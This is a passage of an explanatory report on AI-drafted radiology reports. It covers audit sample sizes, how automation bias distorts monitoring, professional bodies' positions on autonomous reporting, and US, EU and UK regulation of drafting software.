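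A drop in the time radiologists spend on images is a useful early warning. The PACS can record how long an examination stayed open, though not where the radiologist looked. AuntMinnie reports that in the mammography study by Taib and colleagues, median reading time was 25 seconds when the AI marked nothing and 34 seconds when it marked four or more spots. Departments should compare viewing times for similar examinations, because a change in the number of normal ones could shift the average. If viewing time falls while acceptance of AI drafts rises, the department has reason to do more blind rereads, but this pattern doesn't prove poor checking.

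### How many reports to reread

Suppose a department knows from long experience that 1% of its signed reports contain a significant discrepancy, and wants to detect a rise to 2%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The usual approximation for a one-sided test is:

```
n = [1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.02 × 0.98)]² / (0.02 − 0.01)²
  ≈ 792
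```

Here n is the number of reports, 1.645 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.842 to the 80% chance of detection. The department therefore needs about 800 reports, among which it would expect 8 discrepancies at the old rate and 16 at the new one.

Because discrepancies come in whole numbers, the department cannot meet both targets exactly. If it raises an alarm at 13 discrepancies, the chance of a false alarm is about 6% and the chance of detecting the rise is about 81%. If it waits for 14, these fall to about 3% and 73%. It should choose the limit before the audit starts.

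At Northwestern's average of 189 seconds per report without drafts, rereading 800 X-rays would take 42 hours, not counting adjudication. If the department also had to estimate its earlier rate from a sample, it would need about 1,800 reports from each period.

Repeated audits make a false alarm more likely. With a 5% false-alarm rate per audit, four independent audits a year have a 19% chance of producing at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed. The first response to an alarm should therefore be to look at the discrepant cases and, if their cause is unclear, to reread more reports.

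Results for small groups are much less certain. If 80 of the 800 reports are for portable X-rays, a 1% discrepancy rate would produce fewer than one discrepancy among them on average. An alarm set at three discrepancies would have about a 77% chance of detecting a rise to 5%, but would probably miss a rise to 2%. A department worried about portable X-rays, children or a newly installed model version should sample more of those reports.

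### The Royal College's monitoring guidance

The Royal College's monitoring guidance, published in March 2026, covers people (whether staff use the AI as intended), process (whether the AI handles all the relevant studies promptly) and product (whether it detects findings accurately). Language-model tools are outside its scope, so for a findings-first draft it covers the detector but not the model that writes the sentences.

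UK rules that took effect in October 2024 require departments to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation. The inventory must include the current version and the year it was installed. The year alone is too imprecise to trace errors to an update, so departments also need to store the software version with each result.

An AI's results can also shift when the images change, even if the AI stays the same. The guidance describes a breast-screening site where the AI's recall rate tripled, to nearly half of all studies, after an upgrade to the mammography system's software. Setting a new threshold for the upgraded system solved the problem. Departments therefore need to break down results by scanner and image-processing software as well as by AI version. An editorial reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2026) also recommends routine local audits, particularly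 after software or device updates.

The guidance includes a sample audit for pneumothorax. The AI first runs in shadow mode, where clinicians cannot see its results, and the department counts the cases it would have added:

`enhanced detection rate = extra cases found by AI / all confirmed cases`

If there are 50 confirmed cases and the AI finds 4 that the original reports missed, the rate is 8%. The department repeats the audit once the AI is live. For example, if disagreement between the AI and radiologists rose from 3% to 8% over two audits, the department could review the affected cases and monitor more closely. With 100 cases in each audit, a rise that large could still be due to chance, but it is reasonable to start a review on weak evidence.

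Radiologists who stop checking the AI's drafts will disagree with them less often, so an alarm that responds only to rising disagreement would not detect growing deference. The department should also investigate any unexplained fall in disagreement.

### Assess-AI and circular evidence

The American College of Radiology runs Assess-AI, a registry where practices can compare their AI tools' results with those of other sites. Participating practices submit AI results, report text, patient demographics and examination details. According to the College's *Assess-AI FAQs*, a language model extracts the findings from each report, and the registry calculates how often those findings match the AI results. Fees range from $1,500 to $12,500, depending on the number of imaging locations and radiologists, plus a one-time $500 for practices new to the College's registries.

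The American College of Radiology (2026) says its registry supports 12 uses, including detecting brain haemorrhage, pneumothorax and misplaced tubes. Each use concerns a particular finding or measurement, so the registry does not assess a complete AI draft. Practices can investigate disagreements locally with another of the College's tools. In the United Kingdom, the Royal College of Radiologists called in January 2026 for a single national monitoring system with a simple way for clinicians to flag errors.

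The American College calls the extracted findings "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked them. The example prompt in its FAQs allows only "positive" or "negative" for haemorrhage, which leaves no place for "possible haemorrhage". Extraction errors matter most for rare findings. If 100 of 10,000 reports describe a pneumothorax and the language model wrongly labels 1% of the others positive, it adds 99 false cases to the 100 real ones. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025), nine language models read the impressions of 29,766 head CT reports to monitor a haemorrhage tool, and the best AUC was only 0.78.

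Even perfect extraction would leave a deeper problem. If radiologists wrote the reports with help from the AI, its errors may already be in them. Take the earlier model, where m is the share of real findings the draft omits and c1 is the chance that the radiologist misses an omitted finding. If radiologists keep every real finding that the draft mentions, the AI's sensitivity measured against the signed reports is:

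`measured sensitivity = (1 − m) / (1 − m × c1)`

Suppose the draft omits 10 of 100 pneumothoraces, so its true sensitivity is 90%. If radiologists find all 10, the final reports contain 100 cases and the measured sensitivity is correct. If they find only 5, the measured sensitivity rises to 90/95, or 94.7%, and if they find none, it reaches 100%. The AI therefore appears to perform better the more radiologists defer to it. Invented findings have a similar effect, because each one a radiologist accepts counts as correct.

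The knee X-ray experiment by Baltay and colleagues shows how wrong answers can be scored as correct when the reference labels are flawed. Its expert panel found arthritis in five of the 25 knees that the public dataset labelled normal. Under the dataset's labels, students would get credit for agreeing with the AI that one of those knees was normal and lose credit for spotting the arthritis. The panel's answers are not certain either, since its members' readings often differed before discussion.

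The Royal College's guidance suggests that a department may be able to track change over time without having experts establish the truth in every case, provided it uses the same method throughout. This works if radiologists' reliance on the AI stays constant, but if they come to rely on it more, the method will show an improvement that did not happen.

Shadow-mode results avoid this problem because radiologists have not seen the AI output, but the results become outdated when the software changes. A department could keep collecting independent reports by withholding the draft from a random 5% of studies while the software still produces one in the background. In a department that reads 50,000 chest X-rays a year, this would provide 2,500 reports written without drafts. Based on the average time saving per report measured at Northwestern, writing these would take about 20 extra hours a year.

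Studies to be reported without a draft need to be selected at random. If radiologists could choose them, the studies with and without drafts would differ before any reports were written. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* had to change its analysis plan because, as described earlier, some radiologists used the AI viewer mainly for studies tagged as normal.

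## What professional bodies say about assistive and autonomous use

Blind rereads and most of the other safeguards described so far assume that a radiologist looks at every patient's images. The main professional bodies want that to continue for now. They disagree about whether better software could change this, and some use "autonomous" in different senses.

### The American practice parameter

The American College of Radiology wrote its practice parameter for imaging AI with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), and its council approved it at the 2026 annual meeting. Under the College's usual timetable, the parameter took effect on 1 October 2026. The text put to the council covers generative tools as well as detection software, so AI-drafted reports fall within its scope.

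Much of the parameter depends on the term "qualified end-user", which the American College of Radiology defines as a licensed practitioner who can interpret the images independently without the AI, has training in the particular model, and can judge whether its output is valid. This excludes a family doctor who cannot report a chest CT without the software, and a radiologist with 20 years' experience but no training in the drafting program. The definition does not mention radiologists, so a cardiologist who reads heart scans might meet it.

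Dana Smetherman, the College's chief executive, applied a similar test to explanations of AI. According to Radiology Business' *ACR pushes for better explainability of how AI algorithms work* (2025), she wants the AI to be explainable by an expert, meaning "a person who could do the job of the AI, but without the AI".

Each practice should have a governance group that selects, tests, monitors and retires AI models and includes at least one qualified end-user. A clinician who wants a new tool should present the case to the group but not be a member, and developers should not take part in discussions about their own products. A practice with three radiologists may struggle to find anyone impartial who also knows the software.

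The group also keeps an inventory of models that lists each one's version, the date it went live, its test results, the training records and the rules that determine which examinations go to the software. In its announcement, the College tells practices to "define stop rules", the conditions under which they would switch a model off. The text put to the council gives no thresholds, so each practice has to set its own.

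The American College of Radiology recommends additional oversight for models that the US Food and Drug Administration does not regulate, including generative ones. The oversight may include review by an institutional review board, more resources for monitoring, and extra legal or privacy checks.

The College advises against communicating or permanently storing AI output until a qualified end-user has incorporated it into the normal report. In the earlier nodule example, the software sends its coded findings to the PACS before any radiologist has seen them. Keeping them there permanently goes against the advice if the radiologist never uses them. However, another sentence in the same part of the text describes direct release into the PACS or health record as something for each practice to consider. A practice could reasonably read the first passage as the recommendation and the second as a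 reminder to check how its systems are configured.

The College warns briefly about models that produce a whole report, citing unpredictable performance, performance drift, limited clinical validation, and uncertainty over regulation and malpractice liability. It adds that companies were not marketing such models for patient care in the United States when it wrote the parameter. But hospitals can build their own, as Northwestern did, so the warning applies to software that has already drafted reports for real patients.

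The College calls the parameter an "educational tool" and says it is not meant to set a legal standard of care. A practitioner may depart from it with good reason, and should consider recording why if the departure is substantial. The document may still be relevant in court, since a footnote in it cites an Arizona judge who found such standards useful in deciding what a doctor owed a patient.

### The British position

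The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (January 2026) supports assistive use, citing growing evidence for it. It describes autonomous AI as "not currently permissible or well-evidenced", but notes that several large British trials are exploring it. The College proposes that regulators ask for more evidence the more autonomous a tool is and the more its output could affect patients. It also says that before any AI is used, it should be shown to be safe, accurate and useful in varied real-world settings, and its effects on training and workflow should be addressed.

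The Royal College of Radiologists is firmer in its 2026 consultation draft on connecting AI to reporting systems. It expects radiologists to keep issuing the report after AI is introduced, and to keep medicolegal responsibility for the interpretation whether or not they used AI. Its reason is that a human reader also considers the patient's symptoms, earlier images, blood tests and tissue results. This is a good argument against software that receives only the current images, but a weaker one against newer models such as MAIRA-X, which already receives an earlier image, its report and the reason for the examination, although not blood tests or tissue results.

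The Royal College's surveys show that most members support AI, but that it has rarely reduced workload in British departments so far. In a quick survey, 78% of members supported using AI in their specialty. In the College's 2024 census, 69% of radiology departments already had AI tools. On workload, 56% of departments reported no effect and 37% reported an increase, so at most 7% reported a reduction. The census covered AI tools in general, so this result does not contradict the time savings measured with AI drafts.

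The members answered a question about AI in their specialty, which could mean software that outlines tumours for radiotherapy, so none of these figures measures support for reports without a radiologist. In a separate poll that the College commissioned, 80% of the public supported some use of AI in radiology, but only with enough clinical oversight. In September 2026, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, a British expert group, similarly found that public support depends on strong safety standards, human oversight and openness about when AI is in use, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026).

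### Australia, New Zealand, Canada and Europe

The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists (RANZCR) published two position papers in August 2024. *Autonomous AI Position Paper* (2024) calls for a human in the loop, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) asks users to understand a tool's risks and requirements before using it on patients. John Slavotinek, then RANZCR's president, said the college wanted members to "closely supervise AI" (AuntMinnie, *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight*).

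In a summary of both papers, RANZCR (2024) says that humans must stay involved in decisions "no matter how advanced the AI". It warns that generative tools can produce errors that look correct, and tells members not to enter sensitive patient information into public ones. But it defines autonomous AI as systems that work with "limited human intervention", which could include a system whose drafts a radiologist only glances at before approving.

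The American College of Radiology, the Canadian Association of Radiologists, the European Society of Radiology, the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists (RANZCR) and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) also issued a joint statement, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024). They call a system autonomous if it makes diagnostic decisions without direct human oversight, and "augmentative" if it works with a radiologist, which corresponds to assistive use.

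Brady and colleagues do not rule out autonomous use, but they want strict performance standards, continuous testing, and staff who can recognise the software's typical failures and switch it off easily. They also want the system's actions to be easy to identify afterwards. A hospital could not meet that condition if its automatic reports looked the same as those a radiologist had written.

Brady and colleagues also point out that an audit detects errors only after enough have accumulated, and that patients receive wrong reports in the meantime. If software issues 100 reports a day and the hospital audits them monthly, a fault could affect about 3,000 reports before the audit. For earlier warning, Brady and colleagues suggest checking whether each image resembles the training data and comparing the output with a second model's.

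Speakers at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology expected a human to remain ultimately responsible for what AI misses, and expected stricter training and accountability for those who use AI to report chest X-rays, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does AI toll the beginning of the end for chest x-ray reporting?* (2026). The joint statement remains the clearest guide to the Canadian and European societies' views on autonomy, because a signed statement is stronger evidence of a society's policy than a congress session.

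### Four questions compared

| | Who must read the images | Who signs | Disclosure of AI use | What would justify autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American College of Radiology | The user must be able to interpret them without AI | A qualified user puts the output into the report | Each practice decides, unless state law requires it | Not covered in the parameter |
| Royal College of Radiologists | A radiologist, who also verifies text from language models | The radiologist | Vendors declare limits to the radiologist; no rule on telling patients | Evidence in proportion to autonomy and impact |
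| RANZCR | Qualified health professionals take part in interpretation | Not covered in its summary | Not covered in its summary | Nothing, since humans must stay involved |
| Brady and colleagues | A radiologist in augmentative use, nobody in autonomous use | Accountability may extend to the developer and hospital | Patients should know | Strict standards, continuous monitoring and an off switch |

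The American College of Radiology's practice parameter requires a user who could read the images alone, but it does not require that person to read every image before signing, or specify whether to view the images or the draft first. A radiologist who spends five seconds on each study could therefore meet the definition of a qualified end-user.

The bodies also differ on what patients should know. Brady and colleagues think transparency should include telling patients when AI is in use. The American College encourages openness with patients in the context of privacy notices, but the woman with the cough would not learn from a general notice whether software drafted her report.

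The most important disagreement is over what would justify autonomous use. The Royal College and the joint statement set conditions that good enough software could in principle meet, while RANZCR holds that a human would still be needed however well the software performed.

The American College of Radiology has moved between these approaches. In 2020, it joined RSNA in writing to the FDA to oppose autonomous AI. AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* quotes Fleishon and Haffty, who wrote for the two societies, as saying that the necessary level of safety was "a long way off". They wanted assurance that the software would be as safe and effective as the physicians it replaced, including in how it used context and detected secondary findings. Researchers could test this by comparing software with radiologists.

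The letter predates the drafting models described here, so it is now mainly of historical interest. *ACR Response to OSTP RFI on AI Regulatory Reforms*, a later submission to the White House by the American College of Radiology, calls autonomous systems "hypothetical" and says they should be deployed only under the oversight of qualified end-users. Autonomous reports are compatible with this if oversight means auditing samples, but not if it means reading every study, because the system would then no longer be autonomous.

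### The case for reporting without a radiologist

Supporters of autonomous reporting first point to patients who wait too long for results. A normal chest X-ray doesn't help the patient while it sits unread for days, and reading it takes up time the radiologist could spend on an abnormal one. If software could safely report the clearly normal studies, radiologists could spend their time on the rest.

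Developers have concentrated on this use. Oxipit (2025), which has a commercial interest in it, describes its product as the only one with European certification for reporting "high confidence normal" chest X-rays on its own. The software only has to recognise studies that almost certainly show no abnormality and leave the others to a radiologist. Oxipit also repeats a claim by unnamed vendors that such reporting could cover 15% to 40% of a day's chest X-ray reports.

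Hospital leaders also cite cost savings. Mitchell Katz, who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, told a panel in March 2026 that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulation allowed it. Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace* reports that he wants AI to read mammograms first, with radiologists checking only the abnormal ones. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with little money to spare, called the idea "a game-changer". The savings might pay for other care at a hospital like hers.

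On the same panel, David Lubarsky of the Westchester Medical Center Health Network said that for women who are not at high risk, a negative result from his system's AI is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. Radiology Business also quotes him as saying the AI is "better than human beings", but Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) attributes that remark to Katz.

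Lubarsky's figure sounds decisive, but it does not give the share of cancers the software misses. Suppose 10,000 women have mammograms and the software calls 9,000 of them negative. At his rate, about 2.7 of those women have cancer:

```
missed cancers = 9,000 × 3/10,000 = 2.7
if 60 of the 10,000 women have cancer: 2.7/60 = 4.5% missed
if 20 of the 10,000 women have cancer: 2.7/20 = 13.5% missed
```

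The same claim can therefore mean that the software misses about 1 cancer in 22 or about 1 in 7. In the second group, a program that called every woman negative would be wrong only 20 times in 10,000. The rate also depends on how long the hospital followed the women, because a missed cancer may take a year or more to be found. Lubarsky made the claim in a panel discussion, and it is not a published result.

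The MASAI trial found more cancers with AI, but it does not directly support Katz's plan. Radiologists in the trial still read the mammograms, whereas under his plan no radiologist would see the ones the software called normal.

In *AI as a Medical Device for autonomous reporting of chest radiographs*, Kale, Vadera and colleagues tested software on past chest X-rays at a large centre, which is the usual first step. This kind of retrospective validation can use thousands of cases without putting anyone at risk, but it cannot show whether staff would notice a failure once the reports were going out unread. The most important result is the share of abnormal X-rays that the software classifies as normal, broken down by how dangerous the abnormality is.

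Lim and colleagues compared radiologists' reports with AIRead drafts that no radiologist had corrected, though they did not test autonomous reporting. AIRead's drafts had a serious miss in 5.3% of ratings, compared with 13.9% for the radiologists' reports. Taken at face value, these figures imply that sending out the drafts unread would have led to fewer serious misses.

That is probably the strongest published comparison in the developers' favor, and it seems to meet the test in the 2020 letter. But the weaknesses described earlier, including the role of AIRead's maker in the study, make AIRead's lead less convincing. The other four models all did worse than the radiologists. Even if the AIRead result holds up elsewhere, it would support only one product for one kind of examination.

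### Places with no radiologist

The argument for autonomy is different where no radiologist is available, because a radiologist may be the wrong comparison. In an invented example, a program that misses 15% of pneumonias is worse than a radiologist who misses 5%, but better than a clinic nurse who has no training in X-rays and misses 40%.

Brady and colleagues acknowledge the problem but don't resolve it. They note that autonomous AI could provide answers where there are no skilled radiologists, but may lack their judgement. They also worry that AI assistance could affect funding for training and keeping specialists, which might make a temporary shortage permanent.

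The American College's definition of a qualified end-user would exclude the nurse and most general doctors, because they cannot interpret the images alone. Applied strictly, it would keep the software out of the clinics that have the fewest alternatives. The College may not have intended this, since the parameter is written for American imaging practices, but a health ministry that copied the definition would face this problem.

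These clinics would still need a way to find errors. The usual monitoring does not work because they have no radiologists' reports to compare with the software's. They could send a random sample of images to radiologists elsewhere. By the earlier calculation, finding no serious errors in a sample of 300 would give 95% confidence that the serious error rate is below about 1%. A small clinic could collect that many images in a few months, but someone would have to pay for the readings.

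### What a quick signature is worth

Opponents of autonomous reporting argue that a radiologist catches the software's mistakes. Brady and colleagues state that users typically identify an individual failure before the report is final. In the same statement, they warn that radiologists may stop checking AI that is usually right, and that heavy workloads and burnout make this worse. Experiments on automation bias support this warning more than the claim that users typically catch failures. In Taib and colleagues' study, experienced readers using AI missed 61% of the cancers that the software had missed.

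Suppose a department has 10,000 chest X-rays. The software classifies 3,000 as normal with high confidence, a share within the range the vendors claim, but 30 of those show something important. The table compares three ways of handling the 3,000. The 12 seconds comes from the Singapore study, and the other figures are assumptions.

| | Radiologist's time | Abnormalities found | Abnormalities missed |
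|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads them | None | 0 | 30 |
| 12 seconds each, finding 40% | 10 hours | 12 | 18 |
| 60 seconds each, finding 80% | 50 hours | 24 | 6 |

On these assumptions, the quick look is worth having because it finds 12 abnormalities that would otherwise be reported as normal. But it leaves three times as many errors as the careful reading, and the signed report looks the same in both cases, so the doctor who receives it can't tell which review the patient got.

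Checking also becomes less valuable as the software improves. If only 3 of the 3,000 contained something important, the same 10 hours of checking would find about one of them. At Northwestern's average of 189 seconds per report, a radiologist could instead report about 190 waiting X-rays in that time. If 10% of those contained something urgent, 19 patients would get an answer sooner. Autonomous reporting would then have an advantage, but only if the department had a backlog and managers used the time to reduce it rather than to cut staff.

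A radiologist's signature also determines which rules apply. The joint statement calls for an off switch, identifiable actions and continuous monitoring before autonomous AI is deployed. A department that has a radiologist click "sign" on every draft can call its system assistive and avoid these stricter requirements, even if hardly anyone looks at the images. Oxipit describes a British panel in 2025 where concerns about autonomous reporting seemed to fade if a radiologist could sign the automatic report and the hospital had good quality checks. That arrangement is autonomous in practice if the radiologist doesn't open the images.

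Evidence that a department's radiologists find errors in drafts is a better test than a signature. Viewing times and blind rereads would provide some of this evidence. If the rereads show that radiologists rarely catch what the software misses, the department should either give them more time or apply the safeguards meant for autonomous systems.

### Whose interests are at stake

Radiologists have a financial interest in rules that require a radiologist, and their societies campaign on related issues. The American College of Radiology has asked the US government to change how it pays for AI, arguing that clinicians otherwise have little incentive to use it, according to Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology urges HHS to address ‘unsustainable’ AI payment policy*. The College's *ACR 2025 impact report* records $95,000 in grants to oppose letting non-physicians take on more of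 doctors' work. The grants were small and concerned people rather than software, but they show that the College already defends the boundaries of the profession.

The societies' positions are also not fully independent of one another. Five societies signed the same joint statement, so their agreement is closer to one judgement than to five. Slavotinek, who announced RANZCR's papers, is an author of the joint statement. So is Christoph Wald, who chairs the American College's informatics commission, one of the two commissions that developed the practice parameter.

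Those arguing for autonomy have interests too. Katz spoke of "major savings", and Oxipit sells the software. Some replies to Katz were no better supported than his claims. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that reading by AI alone would immediately lead to harm and deaths, but the article gives no data for this prediction. Doctors Council (2026), a union that represents physicians in Katz's own hospitals, said AI should strengthen doctors' judgement and not replace it. Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called the idea unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology chief fires back over claim AI could replace radiologists*.

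A group's stake in a claim is a reason to ask for evidence, but it does not settle whether the claim is right. Monitoring and an off switch are sensible demands whoever makes them, because software can fail in many patients at once. The claim that a human must check every study however good the software becomes needs more support, since it protects radiologists' work and no evidence of the software's performance could overturn it. The Royal College of Radiologists wants a national monitoring system partly so that vendors are not "marking their own homework". For the same reason, neither the companies selling the software nor the radiologists it might replace should be the sole judges of trials of autonomous reporting.

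## Regulation and legal responsibility

The law restricts which drafting products a company may sell, whereas professional bodies can only advise. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that analyses medical images. Most imaging software reaches the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new kind of device can go through De Novo classification instead, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval.

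### Breakthrough designation is not clearance

Three developers have announced a Breakthrough Device Designation for software that drafts radiology reports. A company can get this status before it applies to sell a product. According to FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program*, the designation gives companies more contact with agency staff, a chance to agree on a clinical protocol in advance, and priority in the review queue. NIH's *Breakthrough Device Designation Requests* (2023) states that the programme "does not lower the bar for safety or benefit".

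Mosaic Clinical Technologies, owned by the large practice Radiology Partners, announced the first of the three breakthrough designations in March 2026, for Cognita Chest X-Ray. Aidoc (2026) followed in June with First Read, also for chest X-rays, and Harrison.ai in November. Aidoc and Harrison.ai said that their products were for investigational use only and that the FDA had not cleared or approved them. In June, Palmer (2026) reported in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* that the agency had not authorised any tool of this kind.

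A designation covers a device for a particular use, which may be much narrower than the product's full range of uses. First Read's designation is for four life-threatening findings, but an Aidoc spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the software would draft text on more than 100. The FDA generally cannot disclose a designation before it authorises the device, so until then the public usually has only the company's account of what the designation covers.

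By 30 June 2026, the FDA had granted 1,320 designations, and 210 of the designated devices (16%) had received marketing authorisation. Some of the others were designated recently and may still be authorised. The agency's list of the 210 includes no report-drafting product, but a product cleared without a designation would not appear on it.

The companies' other products add to the confusion, because a company can truthfully say it has "FDA-cleared AI" while its drafting software remains uncleared. In January, Aidoc (2026) announced clearance for software that moves urgent abdominal CT scans up the worklist. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to a2z Radiology AI for Unified-Triage* describes a similar product for seven conditions.

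| Company | Cleared in the United States | Drafting product | Latest stated US status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aidoc | CT triage | First Read | Not cleared (June 2026) |
| Harrison.ai | Annalise Enterprise | Draft reporting software | Not cleared (November 2026) |
| a2z Radiology AI | CT triage for seven conditions | a2z-Drafter | Not cleared (November 2026) |

### Why a full draft is hard to authorise

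A manufacturer can test a pneumothorax detector by measuring how often it finds a pneumothorax and how often it raises a false alarm. But a full draft report may mention thousands of findings, each with a location, a severity and a change since the last scan. Louis Blankemeier, who runs Cognita, told Palmer that testing every one "would be infeasible".

Findings-first software is easier to test because its list of findings is fixed. a2z Radiology AI reports that it evaluated each of a2z-Drafter's 182 findings separately against criteria set in advance. Harrison.ai's announcement describes an internal validation on 14 urgent findings, which does not show how the draft performs on other findings. Regulators could ask for detailed evidence on the dangerous findings and a test on a sample of the rest, but this could miss a rare, serious error.

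AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* describes a request to exempt radiology AI from premarket notification. The petitioners argue that manufacturers often limit what they offer in the United States because the process is burdensome. a2z's products fit that pattern, since its American product is cleared for seven conditions and its European product is certified for 182 findings. However, the American product is a triage tool and the European one also supports drafting, so the gap is not due to the American process alone.

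### Why the input matters

Software that writes only the impression faces lighter rules. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a program falls outside the legal definition of a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or certain other signals.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or offers recommendations.
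4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Image-to-text software fails the first criterion, and so does the detector in a findings-first system, because finding and measuring a nodule are both image analysis.

A program that turns dictated findings into an impression passes the first criterion because it works from text. It can fail the third if it gives a single diagnosis instead of several options. However, according to the version of the guidance transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example in the guidance is software that summarises a radiologist's findings and proposes a diagnosis for the radiologist to review, revise and finalise.

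Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute told Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, that the FDA would have regulated software that writes impressions from a radiologist's findings under its 2022 guidance. Two programs could now write the same sentence, "Right lower lobe pneumonia", and be subject to different rules because one analyzed the images and the other worked from the radiologist's findings. The distinction makes some sense, since a radiologist who has just dictated the findings can check the impression against them. But it means a hospital may buy impression software whose accuracy the FDA has never reviewed.

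The FDA considers that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the user is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. It also cites automation bias, which it says increases when action is urgent. An impression tool sold specifically for suspected strokes would therefore be harder to fit within the allowance than one for routine follow-up scans. The guidance is non-binding, and the FDA replaced its 6 January version on 29 January.

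### A claim of "FDA-cleared" drafts

In July 2026, the Florida teleradiology company Natoe AI (2026) advertised "FDA-cleared AI-generated structured pre-read drafts" that radiologists review and sign. This claim appears to conflict with Palmer's report a month earlier. The announcement does not name a cleared product or give a clearance number that a hospital could look up.

Natoe AI's FDA clearance most likely covers the software that detects findings, not the system that writes the report. In a product profile, the company describes "FDA-approved" models that analyse the images and language models that generate the preliminary report. In another release, it says that cleared models flag findings before the platform writes the text. A hospital should ask for the clearance number and check the indications for use in the FDA's public database.

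Other companies combine products in a similar way. RADIN Health (2026) describes how AZtrauma, which the FDA has cleared to detect fractures, dislocations and joint effusions on X-rays, sends its results to RADIN's reporting platform. If AZtrauma marks a wrist fracture and a template inserts "Fracture of the left wrist", the sentence stays close to what AZtrauma is cleared to detect. If a language model adds that the fracture is recent and needs surgery, the report contains two claims that were not in AZtrauma's results.

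It is less certain whether the writing step needs its own clearance. The FDA treats a summary of a legally marketed detector's output as medical information, which software may process without falling under the device rules, provided it uses the detector's results as the labelling allows. A triage product may have clearance only to reorder the worklist, and a draft that states its alert as a finding uses it for diagnosis. The American College of Radiology advises against using triage software this way unless the practice has made an informed decision to use it "off-label", meaning outside its authorised purpose. The FDA's example of an exempt summary also starts from a radiologist's findings, so it does not clearly cover a draft built from a detector's output.

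### Research use and hospital-built models

Uncleared drafting software is already in clinical use through research. Palmer reports studies, overseen by institutional review boards, at Radiology Partners practices and among Aidoc's customers. Hartford HealthCare, a Connecticut hospital system, planned to try First Read in its emergency departments and intensive care units. A review board's approval allows a particular study under a protocol but doesn't allow the company to sell the product, and it is little evidence of whether the drafts are accurate enough for routine use.

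The FDA's four criteria concern what software is intended to do, with no exception for models that hospitals such as Northwestern build for themselves rather than sell. The American College of Radiology's practice parameter describes foundation models that produce a whole report as "not currently regulated by the FDA for use in patient care". Read literally, this conflicts with the FDA's position that software analysing medical images remains a device, and with the College's own summary of the January guidance, which puts such software under FDA oversight. The statement is better read as meaning that the FDA had not authorised any of these models, rather than that it has no power over them.

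The hospital also takes on work that a manufacturer would otherwise do. It has to define the model's intended use, write the instructions, test each version and investigate failures. If a patient is harmed, the hospital may be held responsible for both choosing and designing the model.

### State laws on review and disclosure

Federal law mostly regulates the AI product, while states regulate doctors and medical practice. Texas Senate Bill 1188, passed in 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they act within their licence and review the records the AI creates, and requires them to tell patients they are using it. California's Assembly Bill 3030, passed in 2024, requires a disclaimer on clinical messages to patients written by generative AI, but exempts messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed. A signed radiology report would probably be exempt even if it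 counted as such a message. A patient in Texas might therefore be told that AI helped with the diagnosis, while a patient in California with an identical report is not.

Like a signature, a legal duty to review the text does not guarantee a careful reading of the images.

### European certification and the AI Act

In the European Union, manufacturers of higher-risk medical devices need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products. On 12 November 2026, a2z Radiology AI announced that Scarlet NB B.V. had certified a2z-Drafter under the Medical Device Regulation. The software is in Class IIb, the second-highest of the four risk classes, and is for adults only.

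The certificate applies to a2z-Drafter, which supplies the findings and leaves the text to the hospital's reporting system, so it does not establish that AI may write the report. The company expects the physician to review the complete study independently. If a hospital connects a language model that adds a wrong diagnosis, the certificate for a2z-Drafter does not cover that addition.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An AI medical device generally counts as high-risk if it needs a notified body's assessment. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.

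These duties do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices.

Article 14 could improve the design of drafting software, for instance by leading manufacturers to make it easy to reject a sentence or see which findings the software checked. Its provision on automation bias may have less effect, because in the studies described earlier, warnings and general teaching about AI did not reliably stop clinicians from following wrong advice. The Act also does not say whether radiologists should see the images or the draft first, so a manufacturer could give them a clear warning and still show them the draft first.

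### The British review

The UK government set up its National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. In its January 2026 position, the Royal College of Radiologists asked for the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), to review AI tools whenever their models change significantly. It also wants the MHRA to publish a summary of its confidence in each tool's training data.

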